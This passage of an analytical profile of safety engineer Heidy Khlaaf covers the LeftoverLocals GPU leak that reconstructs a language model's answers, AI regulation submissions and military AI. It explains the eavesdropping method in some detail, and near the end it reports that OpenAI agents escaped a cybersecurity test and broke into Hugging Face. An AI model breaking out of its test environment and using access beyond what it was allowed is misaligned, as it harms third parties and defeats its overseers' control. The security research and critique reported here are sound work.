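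The attacker then waited for the final layer, which turns the network's internal result into a choice of token. This layer multiplies that result, a list of 4,096 numbers, by about 128 MB of weights. The weights are far too large to steal from local memory, but the attacker had already downloaded them. The list does fit in local memory, so the attacker could steal it, multiply it by the weights, and get the same token as the victim. The attacker rebuilt the answer by repeating this for every token.

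The attacker's copy of the answer had some mistakes. The program repeated a token when it ran twice in a row and missed one when it ran too late. It also sometimes substituted a word with a similar meaning, such as "Facebook" for another company's name. Sorensen and Khlaaf described the text as more than good enough to reveal the answer, but gave no error rate.

Sorensen and Khlaaf also made the attack easier by modifying llama.cpp, the program they eavesdropped on. In its final step, the original stored partial results in local memory instead of the list that the attacker needed. They replaced this part with their own code, which followed common practice for GPUs. They showed that ordinary devices leaked data, but they demonstrated the eavesdropping only on the modified program. They wrote that a more complex method would work on the original.

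The attacker also needed a program running on the same machine at the same time as the victim's. Large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft were unlikely to let customers share a GPU this way. On phones, a malicious app couldn't read GPU memory from the background, so it had to run beside the victim's app or swap places with it quickly. Websites couldn't carry out the attack, because browsers clear the memory first. The danger was greatest on computers shared by several people, and it remained even when each user's programs ran in a separate container, a common way of isolating software.

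### Devices, disclosure and fixes

Sorensen and Khlaaf wrote that they tested 11 devices from seven GPU makers, but their tables list 14, of which eight leaked. The makers' responses below come from their paper, from AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* and from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws:

| GPU maker | Devices tested | Result | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
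| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air, MacBook Air | All leaked | Fixes in the newer A17 and M3 chips |
| AMD | Two graphics cards and a processor with built-in graphics | All leaked | Optional protection, from May 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Two phones | Both leaked | Patch for some devices |
| Imagination | One phone | No leak, but Google found leaks on other devices | Fix released in December 2023 |
| Arm | A tablet and two phones | Some leftover data | Arm concluded that the data came from the same program, so nothing had leaked |
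| NVIDIA | One graphics card | No leak | Confirmed that it was unaffected |
| Intel | One small computer | No leak | No reply to the researchers, though CERT/CC lists it as unaffected |

Earlier academic work had shown that NVIDIA GPUs leaked local memory, and Sorensen and Khlaaf suspected that this research was why the newer card they tested did not leak.

Trail of Bits reported the flaw to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. The company postponed publication from 11 December to 16 January 2024 after GPU makers asked for more time. Apple first replied on 13 January. A retest that month showed that the iPad no longer leaked, while the MacBook Air still did. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen, 2024), a conference talk later that year, still listed the MacBook's M2 chip as unpatched.

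AMD's fix is a new operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears data between them. An administrator has to turn it on, and AMD expects it to slow some systems down. The Windows driver that AMD lists as containing the fix for the series that includes the RX 7900 XT dates from June 2025, almost 17 months after the flaw became public. When AMD revised its notice that July, it was still planning an October 2025 Windows driver for the older RX 6000 series, which includes another card that leaked data.

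Clearing memory reliably is difficult. A Linux driver for AMD GPUs already cleared it, but used a separate kernel to do so, and an attacker's kernel could run before that one. Programmers can make their own kernels erase local memory before finishing, but the relevant code is often deep inside libraries that other people wrote. Compilers may also remove the erasing step because it appears to do nothing. For these reasons, Sorensen and Khlaaf wanted GPU makers to fix the problem.

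The trouble was partly that people disagreed over what a GPU should guarantee. Microsoft told CERT/CC that the behaviour was by design and closed its case. But the rules for Vulkan, a widely used GPU programming interface, require implementations to respect an operating system's guarantees about keeping programs' memory separate. Sorensen and Khlaaf cited this rule as evidence that several platforms were at fault. They knew of no common security specification for GPUs and no standard test for such leaks.

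### Reviewing code without a stated use

Trail of Bits wrote that its threat model for YOLOv7 was meant to draw attention to general threats that developers should consider before deploying the model, so it covered no specific application or deployment. This differs from Khlaaf's own method, which starts from a stated use.

The best reason for this choice is that YOLOv7 is a shared component. A warehouse robot and a traffic camera can both use it, and a configuration file that runs code is a flaw in both. By reviewing the code once, Trail of Bits could warn everyone who had copied it, and each developer could then consider their own use. The company also had no client for the review, so it had no particular deployment to study.

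Its rating system also suits this purpose because it gives each issue a difficulty rating instead of a frequency. Reviewers can judge difficulty by working out what access and knowledge an attacker would need, without estimating how often someone will attack. This avoids the problem of missing likelihoods, which weakens Khlaaf's index. But the system defines high severity by the number of users affected and by reputational, legal and financial damage. It doesn't mention injury or death, which come first in Khlaaf's severity categories.

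Leaving out the deployment also makes the ratings less informative. A malicious configuration file poses little risk to a factory that trains its own models and accepts no outside files, but a cloud service that lets customers upload such files could lose control of its servers. The report's "high" rating is the same for both. The advice to stop end users from supplying files partly makes up for this, since it limits the conditions in which people should use YOLOv7, much as an ODD would.

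An assessor following the white paper would have chosen a use for the model, such as detecting pedestrians from a car at night, and asked who could be hurt if it missed someone. The answer would depend on the model's error rates in the dark and for different kinds of pedestrian, and on what the car does when the model is unsure. The YOLOv7 team examined none of this, and the reports on YOLOv7, safetensors and LeftoverLocals contain no ODD or Hazard Risk Index. These projects therefore provide no evidence about whether Khlaaf's method for assessing risk works.

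## Her advice to governments and her move to the AI Now Institute

While Khlaaf ran the practice at Trail of Bits, she advised the British and US governments. On 7 September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a UK government team that evaluated the risks of the most capable AI models, announced a "deep collaboration" on cybersecurity with Trail of Bits, to be led by Khlaaf.

The Taskforce reasoned that a model that could write software nearly as well as humans could make cyberattacks more dangerous, and that one good at modelling biology could do the same for biological threats. It wanted a neutral third party to develop the tests because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the Taskforce's researchers deep access to their models.

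On 30 October the Taskforce's chair, Hogarth (2023), reported that it had 11 partner organisations, working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by models. The Taskforce would present its research on 1 November, the first day of the AI Safety Summit. The government launched the Taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, at the summit. The AI Now Institute credits Khlaaf with leading the cyber evaluations for that launch.

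In these announcements, neither the government nor AI Now identified the models she tested, the tasks or the results. The UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, later wrote that it had shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies. Outsiders therefore have much less information about her tests than about the YOLOv7 audit, for which Trail of Bits published every issue it found.

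### The submissions to two US agencies

Khlaaf's views on regulation are much easier to trace. She alone wrote the June 2023 response to NTIA, the telecommunications agency, and she wrote the July response to OSTP, the White House science office, with Michael Brown. The passages on safety cases, regulation by sector and licensing are almost identical in both, so this advice is hers. The material on software vulnerabilities appears only in the joint response.

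In both documents she asked developers to make claims precise enough to disprove. For example, a developer could claim that its model flags at least 99% of suspected strokes in scans from a particular type of machine, rather than claim that "our model is safe." The developer would then support the claim with a safety case, and an independent regulator would decide whether the evidence was good enough.

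NTIA had described an audit as a check of performance against accepted benchmarks. Khlaaf objected that a benchmark may have nothing to do with the claim being audited. A model's score on a medical exam, for instance, is little evidence of how well it reads stroke scans. She would use benchmark results only as evidence for a specific claim. She also criticised NTIA's definition for omitting independence, which the safety standard IEC 61508 requires.

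Khlaaf wanted AI regulation to follow the existing rules of each sector. She considered full safety cases too demanding for non-critical uses, and wanted new rules only where AI creates new harms, such as discrimination by facial recognition. She opposed a general licence for AI, arguing that AI systems have no "unique software components" that would justify one and that any definition of AI would probably cover much ordinary software. But she supported licences for safety-critical uses once a regulator had accepted the safety case.

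Her objection holds against a licence covering every program that uses machine learning, but it is weaker against one covering only models above a certain level of capability, which would exempt almost all software. It is also in some tension with her own work on Codex, which needed an unusual kind of assessment.

NTIA also asked whether accountability rules might hold back innovation. Khlaaf answered with a safety engineering principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. To show that a rule costs too much, a company would have to know what level of risk is acceptable and what compliance costs. She wrote that no legislature or regulator had set the acceptable level for AI, and that developers had offered no evidence of the cost. Without public limits,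 society implicitly accepts whatever limits suit the people who build and sell the systems. She would let businesses set their own limits only in low-harm areas.

NTIA received more than 1,440 comments. When it published its recommendations in March 2024, its administrator, Alan Davidson, told reporters that "high risk" would look different in each sector, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024). The agency also recommended registries of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits. This is close to Khlaaf's position, but the resemblance isn't evidence that she influenced the result, since many others also commented.

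### Measuring capabilities before judging risk

In both responses, Khlaaf recommended testing what a model can do before assessing its risks, as her team had done with Codex. An assessor has to compare each hazard with a tolerable level of risk, which requires knowing how the model performs.

Suppose a water company needs 30 days to install the fix for a publicly known software flaw, and worries that criminals will use an AI model to exploit it. The danger rises sharply if the model cuts the time an unskilled attacker needs to write a working attack from 60 days to two, but changes little if the model's attacks never work. Listing hazards doesn't produce these figures, so someone has to measure them. The test also has to resemble the use in question, which is why Khlaaf asked for benchmarks specific to an application and recommended operational design domains (ODDs) to both agencies.

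Brown and Khlaaf told OSTP that researchers were still testing models mostly by manual experiment, and that no effective systematic method existed for evaluating the models' cyber capabilities. They urged government, universities and industry to invest in one.

### The 2023 judgement on finding software flaws

In the same response, Brown and Khlaaf called generative models "ultimately poorly suited for vulnerability discovery and remediation", particularly for previously unknown flaws. They argued that language models are designed for human languages, which differ from computer languages, and that a model might seem to detect a flaw because its training data included articles about that program. They wrote that language models did no better than random guessing, and sometimes worse, on programs that weren't publicly available. They cited a Trail of Bits experiment from March 2023, in which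 Codex and GPT-4 failed to match human auditors of smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain.

Brown and Khlaaf had more hope for graph-based models, which represent a program as a network of connected parts. These had outperformed traditional scanners at finding some kinds of flaws. They wanted security teams to use such models alongside existing tools, and asked the government to fund graph-based models more aggressively.

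Their description fits the models of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks at just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% by the time of the report. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about sixfold a year. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling every eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

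These figures come from a narrow set of tasks and don't separately measure the discovery of new flaws. But language models have since found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, so the forecast implied by "ultimately" was wrong. Brown and Khlaaf had treated a weakness of 2023 models as a consequence of how language models work.

They were more cautious about attackers, warning that advanced or specialised models might let people with little skill exploit known flaws before anyone had fixed them. Trail of Bits made this sound like an established fact in its blog summary, writing that AI had "significantly lowered" the expertise and time an attack required. The full response mostly described a potential danger, which was closer to the evidence in 2023. The growth in the institute's figures has made the warning more serious.

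The advice to measure has held up much better than the forecast. A single judgement from 2023 soon became misleading, but the UK institute could follow the change because it kept testing, and it has now evaluated more than 30 models. There is no sign that the OSTP response prompted this testing, and the institute's own Taskforce had argued for evaluations independently.

Khlaaf applied a similar standard to Mythos in April 2026. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of her remarks, she told The Observer that Anthropic had provided no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates. She had raised the same issue with OSTP, because people must check nearly every warning from a scanner by hand. A tool that finds ten real flaws among 20 warnings saves far more work than one that finds ten among 1,000.

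She also called the Mythos announcement "a marketing post". The UK institute, an outside evaluator, tested the model and found it unusually capable, which answers part of that criticism. Its tests don't provide the false-positive rates she asked for.

### The move to AI Now and the turn to military AI

Khlaaf probably moved to AI Now between 10 March and 22 October 2024, when the institute presented a paper she co-wrote as its own work. Her biography there gives no joining date or reason for the move.

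AI Now had begun a series on military AI that June with the post *Safety and War*. The post has no named author, but parts of it closely follow Khlaaf's response to NTIA, including the warning that people with a stake in AI systems set the risk limits when the law doesn't. It applies the argument to Lavender and Gospel, systems that Israel used to select targets in Gaza. AI Now wrote that the systems had contributed to a heavy civilian death toll and that nobody had published evaluations of them.

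The institute concluded that militaries should stop using AI until rigorous evidence shows that it is safe enough. It called the lack of evidence "strong evidence in support of a moratorium". Missing evidence doesn't prove that every military use is dangerous, and a program that schedules truck repairs is much less risky than one that selects targets. But for targeting, the conclusion follows the logic of a safety case, in which the operator has to justify the system before using it.

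The October paper was *Mind the Gap*, by Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, which the AI Now Institute's *Research* index lists as a paper on the risks of commercial AI in military settings. They argued that policymakers were concentrating on whether AI might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and neglecting its existing use in intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Companies train general models on large amounts of personal data, which could help an army or a hostile state find and target people. Limits on computing power or on publishing a model's weights don't remove that data.

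They also argued that a commercial model gives attackers new ways into a military system, for example by corrupting the model's training data. This extends a concern from the YOLOv7 audit. As a new remedy, they suggested that militaries might have to keep their AI systems separate from commercial models, and that personal data might have to stay out of those models.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) examined who sets acceptable risk. They traced today's limits for safety-critical and defence systems to the first risk analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War. They argued that governments have agreed no such limits for AI, and that companies and some AI safety organisations have filled the gap. These groups cite an arms race and speculative threats to human existence to justify adopting military AI quickly. Khlaaf and Myers West called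 the result "safety revisionism", in which vague new terms replace established safety methods and lower the standard systems must meet.

Khlaaf and Myers West argued that weaker standards harm the country that adopts them, because its forces end up with unreliable equipment that an enemy can attack. In its summary, the AI Now Institute added that strict nuclear-era frameworks had helped the United States gain its technological advantage. Supporters of rapid adoption could reply that a country can't wait while a rival deploys AI. The nuclear example suggests that high standards needn't prevent technical progress, but it doesn't establish how much they would delay AI.

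### Her 2026 statements on targeting

In a statement published by the AI Now Institute on Anthropic's and OpenAI's negotiations with the US Department of War, Khlaaf opposed using language models to choose targets. She argued that they invent false information and perform poorly in unfamiliar situations, which are common in war. She wrote that their outputs are "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", but named no model, task or study, so the figure doesn't show how often a particular targeting system would be wrong.

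Her suggestion that models are unlikely to solve tasks outside their training data is also too broad, since current systems can solve new problems. But her case doesn't depend on it, because a model could do well on unfamiliar problems and still make too many errors to be used for targeting, where a single wrong answer can kill civilians.

She also questioned the distinction between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system, which recommends targets to a person. People tend to trust automated recommendations, so the person may simply approve them. She argued that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must also be too unreliable for decision support. That goes slightly too far, because a person with enough time and independent information could catch some errors. But whoever relies on that person as a safeguard should have to show how many errors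 that person catches. Khlaaf had made a related point about human oversight in her 2023 white paper.

### Companies as judges of their own risks

In 2023 Khlaaf told NTIA that independent bodies should assess AI systems, and by 2026 she was making the same argument more sharply. That September she told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes". Two weeks later, in a Nature article dated 22 September and listed by the AI Now Institute, she argued that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as firms in aviation and banking do.

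Many developers manage severe risks with capability thresholds. They name a dangerous ability, test their models for it, and promise stronger safeguards once a model has it. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discussed how companies could apply this approach to cyber risks. It noted that companies must also weigh the benefits to defenders, because many of the same abilities help people find and fix flaws.

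The best case for these thresholds concerns harms that haven't happened yet. Nobody can calculate how often AI-assisted biological attacks occur from a record of past ones, and many people could die before such a record existed. But testers can find out whether a model gives useful help with the difficult steps. Because cyber abilities are growing several times over in a year, tests may also reveal a danger before accident statistics could. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), answering the same NTIA request as Khlaaf's, also called for better evaluations because no robust and comprehensive process existed even for the models of the day.

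Khlaaf argues that engineers already know how to assess rare disasters, and that predictions of harm must be open to disproof. Discussing claims that AI could kill everyone, she told CNN in September 2026, "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." She has called such warnings "fear-mongering" and is much more concerned about the unreliability of AI in life-or-death settings.

This is a stronger objection to a general prediction of extinction than to a capability threshold. If a company states that its model can't help a novice break into a certain kind of network, a tester can try to disprove it. Khlaaf and her colleagues had used capability tests similarly when they rated the hazards of Codex. The comparison with nuclear engineering is also limited, because engineers can estimate the chance of a rare reactor accident partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but a person's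 decision to misuse a model has no equivalent failure rate.

Her objection is stronger when companies use capability tests to decide what risk the public should bear. A test can show that a model helps with an attack, but Khlaaf wants legislatures and regulators to decide how much of that risk is acceptable. People can support capability testing without wanting companies to make that decision or run the tests alone. The UK Taskforce wanted both capability tests and independent testers, and Khlaaf worked with it on that basis.

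Both approaches were relevant in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Khlaaf blamed poor engineering. She told TIME that isolated test environments are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI had let this one connect to a service for downloading software. She told Bloomberg that ordinary security measures would have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data. Even if she is right, OpenAI would need to know what its agents can do to decide how strong those measures should be. Khlaaf gave that reason in 2023 for testing capabilities first.
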